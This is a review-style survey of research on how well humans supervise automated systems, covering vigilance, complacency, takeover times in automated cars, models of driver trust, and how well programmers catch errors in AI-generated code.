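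According to the mind-wandering account, people who disengage from a task turn their attention to their own thoughts. Participants report more unrelated thoughts as a session goes on. In a study by Casner and Schooler, pilots flew an airport approach in a simulator and answered questions about what they were thinking. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) report in *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* that the pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they were not interacting with the system. The pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of using the free time to plan the rest of the flight.

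These reports do not prove that mind wandering causes misses, because boredom could cause both. Gouraud and colleagues suggest that trust in a reliable system may free attention for other thoughts, but they accept that mind wandering could also affect trust. In the studies they review, estimates of the time people spend mind wandering range from 24 to 60 percent, so the estimate depends heavily on the task or on how researchers ask.

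Breaks and rewards provide a better test of whether people run out of a mental resource. A telephone call during a session improves performance, but it should not help much if the resource has run out, since answering it also takes effort. Rewards during a session also improve performance, although only briefly, which suggests that people had unused capacity. However, boredom alone does not easily explain why performance declines more when targets are harder to see.

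Two newer accounts try to explain both sets of findings. According to the resource-control account, people's mental resources stay constant, but they gradually lose control over how they use them, and more go to thoughts unrelated to the task. According to the opportunity-cost account, people weigh, not necessarily consciously, the benefit of continuing against other things they could do or think about. A reward or an interruption could change that balance. Hemmerich and colleagues note that the resource-control account has had little testing. One study found that declines in control and vigilance were only weakly correlated, and another found no decline in control at all.

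The causes probably differ between jobs. A driver supervising a car on an empty motorway seems more likely to suffer from monotony. A programmer who checks a rapid series of an agent's commands against a remembered specification is doing something more like the task in which Parasuraman's listeners lost sensitivity.

### The Yerkes-Dodson curve

People often summarise the effects of overload and underload with an inverted U, in which performance is best at moderate arousal or workload. They usually attribute the curve to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published an experiment on mice in 1908. The mice had to learn to choose a white box over a black one, and got an electric shock when they chose wrongly. Stronger shocks made the mice learn faster when the boxes were easy to tell apart, but when the boxes were harder to tell apart, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks.

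Yerkes and Dodson measured how quickly mice learned to avoid shocks of different strengths, using only a few mice in each condition. Later psychologists replaced the strength of the shock with arousal, stress or motivation, and the speed of learning with performance in general. Teigen described this shift in meaning in a 1994 history of the supposed Yerkes-Dodson law.

The inverted-U curve relating arousal to performance is too flexible to be a quantitative law. Researchers have no agreed unit of arousal, and the best level may differ with the task and the person. If performance falls as workload rises, a defender of the curve can say that the person was already past the peak, or, if performance improves, that the person had not yet reached it. Engineers therefore cannot use the curve to calculate how much work to give a supervisor.

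Direct tests of vigilance have given mixed results. In one experiment cited by Hemmerich and colleagues, performance declined markedly at low and high mental load but not at intermediate load. Another experiment did not reproduce this pattern, although the two studies had authors in common.

Better evidence supports the more modest claim that both too little and too much work can do harm. An underloaded supervisor may need more to do, and an overloaded one less. In air traffic control, *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk* (Aich, El Aoufi and Moussa, 2026) reports that existing systems for monitoring the controller's state cannot reliably tell underload from overload.

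### Watching an automated system that sometimes fails

Many supervisors have other work to do while monitoring, unlike Mackworth's servicemen, who only watched a clock. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this situation with 40 people over four 30-minute sessions. On a simple flight simulator, participants steered with a joystick and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. In one group, the routine caught the same share of malfunctions throughout. In the other, its reliability alternated between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the group with constant reliability was detecting far fewer of the routine's failures than the other group.

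A technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gives more detail on what appears to be one of these experiments, with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which one of four gauges drifted out of its normal range. The routine detected 14 of them at high reliability and nine at low reliability, leaving two or seven to the participant, who had ten seconds to notice a missed malfunction and press the right key. Participants' detection rate exceeded 80 percent after the fourth block when reliability varied, but remained low when it was constant. The two groups had performed about equally well in manual practice.

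The researchers had expected this difference because they thought people quickly form a fixed view of a machine that always behaves the same way and stop questioning it, even if it isn't very reliable. For the last 20 minutes, they turned the routine off but left the gauges in place, so the participants had to catch every malfunction themselves. Those who had worked with constant reliability then improved, but still did worse than the others.

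Participants may have had good reason to check the gauges rarely, so a low detection rate alone does not prove complacency. The researchers had told them to concentrate on steering and fuel, and also to supervise the routine. To be sure of catching every failure, a participant had to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in a block. That meant only about nine looks for each failure at low reliability but 30 at high reliability, which may not have seemed worth the interruption to steering.

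If people had been dividing their attention sensibly, those with the less reliable routine would have checked it more and caught a larger share of its failures. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the two constant-reliability groups. This favours complacency as the explanation, but the groups were small enough that a real difference could have gone unnoticed.

When participants in the 1993 study had only the automated system to watch, they detected its failures very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Competition for attention was therefore essential to the problem, and it distinguishes complacency from the vigilance decrement, which appears when people have a single task. Eye-tracking research cited in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) supports this conclusion, since operators who missed the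 automation's errors had looked at its display less often than others had. In two other experiments, placing that display in the centre of the screen did not eliminate complacency, so rearranging the screen is unlikely to solve the problem.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people recover after automation fails. Participants chose routes in a simulated driving trip with help from an expert system, a program that recommended or made decisions. The researchers compared several levels of automation, from no help to a system that made every decision itself, and then removed the help. Immediately afterwards, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide, while those who had worked with intermediate levels were slowed less. Full automation also left people with a poorer understanding of their situation, although they had perceived the basic information about as well as the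 others. Endsley and Kiris concluded that people had processed the information passively because they did not have to decide anything. Choosing a route is much slower than recovering control of a vehicle, so the results cannot be used to estimate how many seconds a driver would lose.

### Differences between people

Research on sleep loss provides the clearest evidence that some people's attention is consistently more fragile than others'. Much of it uses the psychomotor vigilance test, in which a person responds as fast as possible to a signal that appears at random intervals, typically for ten minutes. Researchers usually count a response slower than half a second as a lapse. The test requires almost no learning, so researchers can repeat it without practice distorting the results.

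Van Dongen and colleagues (2004) kept 21 healthy adults awake for 36 hours on three occasions, at least two weeks apart, and tested them every two hours. They controlled how much the participants slept in the week before each session. People who were badly impaired by sleep loss on one occasion tended to be badly impaired on the others, whether they had slept a lot or a little the week before. Depending on the measure, stable differences between people accounted for roughly two-thirds or more of the variation in impairment.

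Employers cannot easily identify people vulnerable to sleep loss by asking how sleepy they feel. The people who felt sleepiest in the 2004 experiment were not necessarily those whose attention suffered most. In an earlier experiment on 48 adults, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) found that two weeks of sleeping six hours a night or less impaired attention as much as one or two nights without any sleep. Participants' ratings of their sleepiness rose much less, so many seem not to have realised how impaired they were. These were healthy young adults doing simple tests. Someone who resists sleep loss well may also still be a poor supervisor when rested.

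Performance on one monitoring task may also be a poor predictor of performance on another. People differ widely on any given task, but those differences are not consistent across tasks, according to earlier research cited in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* (Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues, 2020). Employers selecting supervisors would probably do better to test candidates on a realistic sample of the job than to give them a general vigilance test.

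Questionnaires would be a cheaper way than experiments to identify people who tend to monitor automation too little. Since 1993 researchers have used the complacency-potential rating scale, which asks about attitudes to automation, for this purpose. Many studies have found that scores correlate with task performance or error detection. But Merritt and colleagues point out that the scale mainly measures trust in particular technologies, including obsolete ones such as video recorders. Its supposed division into four factors came from a sample of only 139 people.

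Merritt and colleagues wrote ten new items and tested them on 475 people online. The items formed two groups, one about using automation to reduce workload and the other about monitoring it. They then asked participants how often they would check an automated system in hypothetical situations. Of all the scales they tried, only the new monitoring scale correlated significantly with complacency in these answers (r = −0.42), accounting for about 18 percent of the variation.

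Even this modest figure probably overstates how well the scale would predict behaviour. Participants described their own monitoring in both parts of the same survey, and nobody observed how often they actually checked a machine. People who like to think of themselves as careful could have answered both parts to fit that image.

### Professional air traffic controllers

Experience evidently does not prevent the out-of-the-loop problem. Air traffic controllers are trained to monitor and do it for a living, but Gouraud and colleagues describe a study by Endsley and Rodgers in which controllers were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft when they passively watched recordings of traffic. In a similar study by Willems and Truitt, controllers who monitored passively answered questions about the traffic more slowly and recalled less of it as the load increased.

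Sebastiani and colleagues looked for signs of falling vigilance in brain activity. They recorded the electrical activity of 13 students' brains during the psychomotor vigilance test, then that of professional Italian air traffic controllers during two 45-minute simulations based on real traffic data from Munich airport. One simulation was almost fully automated, so the controllers mainly supervised. The paper reports ten controllers in its summary but 14 in its methods. Performance declined as vigilance fell, and the brain signals associated with lower vigilance were similar in students and controllers. A computer could use these signals to classify the controllers' vigilance with up to 84 percent accuracy, and was only slightly less accurate with two electrodes.

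Such results have encouraged some researchers to build automation that takes over more work when brain signals change. Aich and colleagues' review of 34 studies on measuring or predicting vigilance in air traffic control suggests caution about using these methods in live operations. About two-thirds of the studies recruited professional controllers, but most had only 10 to 30 participants and nearly all took place in simulators or laboratories. Four used data from real shifts or realistic operations.

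Twenty of the studies trained a computer model to recognise states such as fatigue, workload or low vigilance. Reported accuracies ranged from 64 to 100 percent, but most researchers trained and tested their model on data from the same people. A model can score well on such a test by learning how particular individuals behave when tired, and then fail on someone new. The 64 percent came from a study of 14 people that tested its model on people whose data it had not been trained on. Guessing would have given about 50 percent. In another study, which used eye and heart measurements from 36 people, accuracy dropped markedly when the researchers tested the model on new people.

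None of the 34 studies tested a model both on new people and with data from live operations. Aich and colleagues also found little agreement on how eye and heart measurements change as vigilance declines, and concluded that any system would need calibrating to each controller. They did not search two large engineering databases, so they may have missed relevant work.

### Do laboratory results overstate the problem?

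Peter Hancock, a human factors researcher, has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the experiments, in which people lose attention because they are made to watch something dull that they have no reason to care about. Professionals have a stronger motive to keep watching. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study in which people examining mammograms did not get worse at detecting signs of cancer over time. Other research they review found that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control the pace, as people examining images often can.

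Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should be more realistic, but reject the conclusion that the decrement is artificial. They cite studies in which drivers of automated cars became worse at detecting critical events over time, and others with similar declines in surveillance and military monitoring. The mammogram study is good evidence that a decline is not inevitable when the stakes are high. It is weaker evidence about supervising automation, because a person examining images has to judge every one, while a supervisor may have nothing to do for hours.

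Laboratory experiments may also understate the problem because failures happen so often in them. In Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, 18 people supervised a simulated aircraft that steered the wrong way round obstacles in 40 percent of trials, a rate chosen to collect enough errors for the brain recordings. In the 1992 complacency experiment, even the more reliable routine failed 12 times an hour. If a system needs human intervention only once in 1,000 hours, an experimenter would have to observe its supervisors for about 10,000 hours to see ten failures.

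Rarer failures are probably harder to catch. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of events that were targets from 2 to 36 percent, and people detected a smaller proportion of the targets when they were rarer. But many real systems fail far less than 2 percent of the time, and nobody knows whether the trend continues at the same pace at lower rates. The targets in that experiment were slightly larger discs on a screen, and real failures may be more obvious or may set off an alarm.

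Because these differences have opposite effects, an engineer should not use a laboratory miss rate directly in a safety calculation. Comparisons between conditions, such as the finding that people catch fewer failures when they must also attend to other tasks, are more likely to hold at work. Short sessions also limit what experiments can show about fatigue. Mackworth's watch lasted two hours and the complacency experiments used half-hour sessions, whereas a controller's fatigue, as Aich and colleagues point out, builds up over several days and nights of shifts.

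## Driving simulators: taking back control from an automated car

A driver who notices that an automated car is failing still has to take back control while it is moving. Driving simulators let researchers measure how long this takes without putting anyone in danger. The participant sits at a steering wheel and pedals in front of a screen, and the experimenter decides when the automation reaches its limit.

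Most of these experiments simulate conditional automation (level 3), in which the car drives itself and the driver may do something else but must take over on request. Others simulate level 2, in which the driver must watch the road throughout.

### From the alert to the first steering input

Suppose a level 3 car detects a crashed vehicle in its lane and sounds an alarm while the driver is reading on a phone. The driver looks up at the road, puts the phone down, and moves both hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. The driver also has to work out what is wrong, see whether the next lane is free, and decide whether to brake or steer. These stages overlap, so a driver may be holding the wheel before understanding the scene.

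Researchers can time when the driver's eyes first move, when they reach the road, when the hands return to the wheel, and when the driver first makes real use of the controls. They usually report the last as the takeover time, and many define real use as a steering angle of two degrees or a brake pedal pressed a tenth of the way down. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) prefer this definition to one based on when the hands return, which seems to depend more on reflex and varies little between scenarios.

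A two-degree turn of the wheel shows that the driver has begun to act, but the car may not yet be under control. Published takeover times end at this first action, so they are shorter than the time until the driver has effective control, which is what a safety engineer needs to know.

### How long drivers take

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied handovers without an emergency, such as those before a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six people travelled at 70 mph in a simulator, either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car, until the system prompted them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). At 70 mph, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. Drivers took longer, and their times varied more, when they had been reading. The researchers advised designers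 to plan for the range of takeover times and not just the average (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017).

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) has the largest collection of data, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Its 520 average take-over times, each for one group or experimental condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 and a standard deviation of 1.45. The standard deviation describes differences between these averages, not between drivers, so it cannot show how often a driver will be late.

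Takeover times can vary much more in one experiment than in another. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, takeovers took 3.98 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.85 and a range from 1.1 to 16.3. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, the mean was 3.12 seconds and the standard deviation only 0.62. The means differ by less than a second, but if both sets of times followed a lognormal distribution, about 7 percent of takeovers would last longer than 7 seconds in the gender experiment and only about 1 in 75,000 in the visibility experiment. The 1 in 75,000 estimate is unreliable because the visibility experiment had 30 participants and could not have measured anything so rare.

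Published standard deviations also usually combine between-person and within-person variation, so they cannot show whether screening out slow drivers would reduce the risk.

Across 397 conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation of takeover times. Conditions that increase the average takeover time therefore tend to make it more variable too, which adds to late takeovers.

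### Speed and quality

Drivers tend to take back control more slowly when they have more time. In an earlier review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, the mean takeover time was 1.14 seconds with a time budget of 3 seconds and 3.04 seconds with a budget of 7 seconds. In another experiment, drivers with a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 9.3 seconds. Zhang and colleagues suggest that drivers act as fast as they can only when they need to. When they have time to spare, they check the mirrors and adjust their position first.

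A long takeover time is therefore not necessarily a sign of a poor supervisor. Engineers also can't use times measured with a generous time budget to calculate how many drivers would miss a shorter deadline, because some drivers would hurry if they had less time.

Several studies found that drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A driver who swerves after 1.5 seconds without checking the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who looks first and steers smoothly after three seconds, even though the swerve is more dangerous.

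The visibility experiment shows why researchers need to measure both the driver's first response and the control phase that follows. Participants met 18 traffic situations that differed in visibility, the gap to the car ahead and that car's acceleration. None of these factors affected how soon drivers first responded, but the gap and the acceleration affected how long the control phase lasted. A shorter control phase and a suitable choice of action were associated with a lower risk of collision.

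Researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators, including how close the car came to a collision, how hard it braked and how comfortable the driver felt. These can conflict. For example, braking hard may keep the car further from an obstacle but make the manoeuvre rougher.

The time budget has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the first response. Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers needed at least 4 seconds after taking over to keep collisions below a chosen rate. A budget of 7 seconds, common in these experiments, would then leave 3 seconds for the first response. In the earlier illustration, where response times had a median of 2.5 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.4, only 0.5 percent of drivers took longer than 7 seconds, but about 32 percent took longer than 3 seconds. The 4-second figure comes from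 one set of conditions, and an easier manoeuvre would need less time.

Published recommendations for takeover time budgets run from 5 to 15 seconds, a range that includes the 10 seconds in UN Regulation 157. Liang and colleagues argue that a budget can be too long, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may treat an early request as a false alarm. Their evidence that very long budgets make takeovers worse is mostly about comfort and efficiency, and one study they review found that older people preferred 45 seconds to 15.

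*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two real vehicles left their lane, on average, about half a second after requesting a takeover. Drivers who waited for that request would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

### What makes takeovers slower or faster

Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. Such comparisons give better evidence of cause than comparisons between different experiments. The table shows the average change in mean takeover time.

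| Condition | Change in seconds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Larger time budget | +1.35 | Statistically significant |
| Holding a device | +1.33 | Statistically significant |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 | Five or fewer studies |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 | Statistically significant |
| Takeover the driver could anticipate | −0.54 | Five or fewer studies |
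| Any takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 | Statistically significant |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual request alone | −1.41 | Five or fewer studies |

Holding a phone increases takeover time much more than looking at a fixed screen does, partly because the driver has to move their arms from the task to the controls. In an experiment by Zhang and others, this movement took longer than noticing and understanding the request to take over. Tasks that were only auditory or mentally demanding had no clear effect on takeover time, though they could still affect what the driver does next.

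A statistical model fitted to all 520 averages gives a smaller effect for handheld devices. In a typical urgent takeover, holding one raises the estimated mean time from 2.15 to 2.71 seconds, or about 26 percent. If the same percentage increase applied to a slow driver who would otherwise need 6 seconds, that driver would need about 7.6 seconds and miss a 7-second deadline.

There is little evidence here about sleepiness. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their main analyses because many studies did not record it. The result for closed eyes is not a substitute, because people can close their eyes without being sleepy. Liang and colleagues distinguish drowsiness, a strong inclination to sleep, from fatigue, which can also come from long monotonous monitoring. Either can reduce a driver's ability to take over. An average effect of sleepiness would also not show the large differences between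 drivers, since sleep loss consistently impairs some people more than others.

Some researchers now study drivers who have been asleep. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulated car reclined the driver's seat to 45 degrees and told the driver whether sleeping was allowed. When the driver had to take over, the car raised the seat and gave 30 seconds' notice, three times the minimum that UN Regulation 157 normally allows before the car begins to stop.

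Age has an inconsistent effect. Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference in six experiments that compared age groups, even though some compared people of about 20 with people of about 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may also be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't need to. In comparisons between experiments, groups with a higher average age were somewhat slower, but they had often taken part in different kinds of study. Women and men did not differ significantly in the experiment that compared them.

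Years of driving experience might matter more than age, but the meta-analysis did not measure experience. Zhang and colleagues recommend that future studies of age account for it. Their finding about second takeovers concerns practice at taking over, so it does not show that experienced drivers are faster.

### Practice and missing crashes

Drivers were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. This suggests that training could help, but it also makes the average results of many experiments too favourable. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people completed more than one condition, so the averages often include practised responses. Most drivers of real automated cars will have little recent practice, so their next takeover may be more like a participant's first.

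If drivers have 7 seconds to take over and the log standard deviation of their takeover times is 0.4, raising the median from 2.5 to 3.5 seconds increases late takeovers from 0.5 to about 4.2 percent. An engineer who used practised drivers to estimate the risk for unpractised ones could therefore underestimate it by a factor of about eight.

Some experiments give participants a lot of practice. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, drivers practised for 5 to 10 minutes and then faced four emergencies in about eight minutes. They could not predict where each obstacle would appear, but they must soon have expected another.

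In that experiment, the researchers also stopped a run and deleted its data if the driver crashed. This is reasonable for studying how people avoid obstacles, but it removes the cases that matter most for estimating risk. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem in the studies they combined. Participants who never responded were left out of the mean, so the published averages are too low and the spread will usually be too small.

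### A model of trust, perceived risk and workload

A driver's willingness to rely on the car also changes during a drive. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, built a model that tracks trust in the automation, perceived risk and mental workload in each driver. Each has a value between 0 and 1, which the model updates every second:

$$x_{k+1} = a\,x_k + b\,d_k + c$$

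Here *x* is one of the three states, *k* counts seconds, and *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The parameter *a* is inertia, or how much of the current value carries over to the next second. If *a* is 0.9 for perceived risk and 0.99 for trust, the effect of a brief disturbance, such as a scare, halves in about 7 seconds for perceived risk and 69 seconds for trust.

The parameter *b* is the amount a construction zone adds to the state each second. It was usually negative for trust and positive for perceived risk and workload. Jeevanandam and Jain describe *c* as a trend over time, but the state cannot keep rising because *a* is below 1. On an easy road, it settles at *c*/(1 − *a*).

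The model also has three thresholds for each driver. It predicts that the driver will use the automation if trust or workload is above its threshold, or if perceived risk is below its threshold. That makes 12 parameters per driver, few enough to estimate from several minutes of driving.

Sixteen people aged 19 to 31 drove a simulated route with construction zones and could turn the automation on or off. At intersections, the simulation paused and they rated their trust, risk and workload from 0 to 100. The model matched all three ratings to within about 10 points for nine drivers. Its predictions of whether the automation was on were correct more than 80 percent of the time for 13 drivers, but for three of those 13 it predicted that the driver would never switch.

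A harder test is to fit the model to the first half of a drive and predict the second half. Jeevanandam and Jain tried this with the seven drivers the model had described best. For four of them, it correctly predicted use of the automation more than 80 percent of the time. For two others, it did worse than a coin toss and was right only about 40 percent of the time or less.

Among the nine drivers with well-matched ratings, the inertia of perceived risk varied most and that of trust varied least. Some people's sense of danger changed much faster than others', while trust changed slowly in nearly everyone. This is plausible, but the simulated automation never made a mistake, so participants had little reason to lose trust in it. One of the nine seems to have given the same risk rating throughout, since the model reproduced that person's ratings with no error. Both a fast and a slow model fit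 a constant rating, so that driver's *a* for risk is almost uninformative.

Jeevanandam and Jain also found that *a* varied about ten times as widely as *b* and *c*. This does not mean that people differ less in how they respond to construction zones, because with an *a* of 0.99, increasing *b* by only 0.01 would eventually move the state across the entire scale.

### Giving a range instead of a single estimate

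The 2025 model gives a single value for each state, such as 68 out of 100 for trust, without showing how uncertain it is. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026) instead calculate a range of possible values in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*. They assume a maximum size for unknown influences but not how likely each size is, which would be hard to establish from one person's drive.

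For example, suppose a driver's rating implies that trust is between 60 and 70. The model predicts that trust will be between 60.5 and 70 a second later, but unknown influences could move it by up to 2 points either way, so the new range is 58.5 to 72. If the driver then turns the automation off, and previously did so only when trust was below 65, the estimator can discard everything above 65. The next rating may narrow the range further.

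The published method does this for whichever of the three states seem to affect the driver's use of the automation. It sets the allowance for unknown influences to the smallest value that keeps the driver's earlier ratings within the predicted ranges. If a new observation leaves no possible values, the model must be wrong about that driver. The estimator then uses a wider range until the next rating and refits the model.

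Jeevanandam and Jain tested 20 people but excluded three who did not switch the automation on or off in the first part of the drive, and two who crashed. They say they analysed the other 15, but the results table lists only 14. For 11 of the 14, the estimated range overlapped with at least 75 percent of the driver's later ratings. Scores such as 50, 75 and 80 percent suggest that each driver gave only a few ratings in this part of the test.

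A wide range makes overlap more likely. Four drivers scored 100 percent, but the estimates covered, on average, less than half a percent of the possible values for one of them and 38 percent for another. The mathematical guarantee that the range contains the true state holds only if the first part of the drive captured all of the driver's typical behaviour, which Jeevanandam and Jain acknowledge is unrealistic.

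They also used the ranges to predict whether drivers would be using the automation up to a minute later. They scored these predictions on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At 60 seconds ahead, the set-based method averaged 0.82 and a particle filter, a standard method that assigns probabilities to many possible states, averaged 0.76. At 15 seconds ahead, the averages were 0.74 and 0.72. Scores varied widely between drivers, so these small differences are weak evidence that one method is better.

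Both projects checked their estimates against drivers' own ratings, but the research on sleep loss shows that people can misjudge their own condition. Neither project tested whether an estimate of trust or risk predicts a late or clumsy takeover. A driver about to turn the automation off is probably paying attention, and may be less dangerous than one who leaves it on and stops watching the road.

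### Surprise, danger and months without a request

Participants in a simulator know they are in an experiment and can guess that something will happen, so even their first takeover is unlikely to be a complete surprise. Drivers who could anticipate a takeover request responded about half a second faster. An ordinary driver might go months without an urgent request and then receive one while thinking about something else.

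The lack of real danger could make drivers perform worse or better in a simulator than on a real road. In their 2025 experiment, Jeevanandam and Jain told participants that they would receive a $5 bonus for completing the trip without an accident or traffic violation. This may have encouraged care, but losing $5 is a small penalty for a crash. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people may respond more slowly in a simulator because they feel less at risk. But a frightened driver on a real road may brake or steer too hard. Liang and colleagues report that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators. The direction of an effect, such as slower takeovers with a phone in hand, is more likely to carry over to real roads than its size in seconds.

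Simulator sessions are also too short to show how supervision changes with long-term use. Participants in the 2025 experiment spent about an hour in the laboratory, including questionnaires and practice. Months of uneventful driving might make people check the road less, or teach them where the car tends to have trouble. Researchers have to follow drivers on real roads to find out.

Simulator studies are also unlikely to capture the very slowest responses. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from takeovers slower than 99.999 percent of all others, for example because the driver has fallen asleep. Even if each of their 4,556 participants had taken over once, they would probably not have seen one that slow.

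## Experiments on expertise: who notices the machine's errors

In most takeover experiments, an alarm alerts the driver when the car needs intervention. Someone who checks an agent's code or a computer's reading of a scan often gets no alarm and has to recognise the error from the work itself. Knowledge of the task should therefore matter more here than in driving. It might lower the average miss rate, reduce the variation between supervisors, or both. Familiarity with the tool, as distinct from expertise in the task, might also help.

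### Programmers checking a coding agent

Dissanayake and colleagues recorded 36 programmers' experience with Python and with AI agents. Their experiment included silent defects, which passed the automatic checks, to test whether people could find an error without a warning. The six self-rated beginners in Python fixed 16.7 percent of these defects, the 23 intermediate programmers fixed 39.1 percent, and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57.1 percent. People who often gave AI agents multi-step tasks were not measurably more thorough or successful than people who rarely did.

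The percentage gap between beginners and advanced programmers is large, but it is based on few defects. Beginners fixed only two, and even the advanced programmers fixed only eight of their 14. The correlation between skill and success was 0.34, which was barely significant (p = 0.041). The sample of 36 is also too small to rule out a modest benefit from experience with agents.

In one task, the agent wrote code to total each member's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not reveal this defect, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed it. In another task, the code wrongly merged two classes if one began the moment the other ended, and only one of 12 participants fixed that defect.

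Participants left 43 silent defects unfixed. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Unfixed defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Made generic checks, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk that was not the defect | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

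Few people skipped checking altogether. Most of those who failed never worked out how this particular code might be wrong, and some asked the agent to check its own work. Programming skill probably helps most in working out what might be wrong, though the experiment had too few beginners and advanced programmers to test that.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. Some of the extra time went on the repair, so making people review more slowly would not necessarily help. When they succeeded, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing (62 percent, against 43), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Neither eye movements nor smartwatch measurements of heart activity and breathing reliably distinguished success from failure, so a system monitoring these signals would have had little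 basis for warning that someone was about to miss a defect.

### Practice, feedback and a recent failure

Participants fixed 27.8 percent of the silent defects in the session's first round of three tasks and 51.4 percent in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had performed. No comparison group continued without this feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice, the feedback, or suspicion. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had passed made them suspect a trap.

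People went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92 percent of silent-defect tasks in the first round and 91 percent in the second, but the share of tasks in which they recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 percent. This difference remained after the researchers allowed for the difficulty of the tasks. A beginner may therefore have supervised better in the second round than half an hour earlier, without knowing any more Python.

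A recent visible failure may also have made people more careful, but only briefly. Each round included one task in which the automatic checks failed. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after that task, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. That single success may have restored their trust in the agent.

The second group had only six people, and the two groups had different mixes of tasks. The published counts also disagree slightly. Dissanayake and colleagues put the overall success rate after a visible failure at 40 percent, which implies 14 fixed defects out of 35, but the counts for the two groups add up to 13. If the missing one belonged to the smaller group, a standard test on the individual tasks would no longer find a significant difference (p ≈ 0.14). The short-lived effect is worth testing again, but engineers should not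 design around it yet.

### When experience did not help

A larger experiment found no benefit from expertise. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by language models. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a program's result breaks a stated rule. Some researchers hope people can supervise generated code by reading a few assertions instead of the whole program.

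Participants correctly accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but recognised only 49 percent of the incorrect ones. One function was supposed to list the elements that two lists have in common, each once. The incorrect assertion failed when the first list contained a duplicate. Only 10 percent of the participants who saw it noticed the error, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

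In signal detection terms, the programmers rejected 49 percent of the incorrect assertions (hits) and 26 percent of the correct ones (false alarms). That gives a sensitivity of about 0.6 and a threshold of about 0.3, which means they leaned towards accepting assertions. Without that leaning, the same sensitivity would have let them judge about 62 percent of each kind correctly. Telling them to be more suspicious could therefore have cut the miss rate from 51 to about 38 percent, but it would also have raised the false-alarm rate from 26 to about 38 percent. Most of the problem was that they couldn't reliably tell correct assertions from incorrect ones. Because these figures pool everyone's answers, a typical person's sensitivity may be somewhat higher.

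Neither programming experience, Python expertise, practice in writing assertions nor use of language models predicted accuracy. This conflicts with the result for the coding agent, for several possible reasons. Most of the 86 programmers had at least moderate Python skills, so few were beginners. The coding-agent participants could run tests, and skill may help more with devising a test that exposes an error than with reading a line of logic. The earlier result, with its 13 people at the two extremes, may also have been partly due to chance.

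Kaufman and Murali listened to ten more programmers think aloud as they made 50 judgements. They got 11 wrong, and had used intuition in seven of those. When they compared an assertion with the function's description clause by clause, they could see that a requirement was missing. For subtler errors, they had no obvious clause to compare.

In the debugging experiment reported in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), novices did much better with a language model's help, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it. Results varied more among programmers working without the model, presumably because their expertise differed, so AI help might narrow the spread partly by holding back the best programmers. The experiment counted the bugs people fixed, not the model errors they noticed, so it is only indirect evidence about supervision.

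### Confidence and detection

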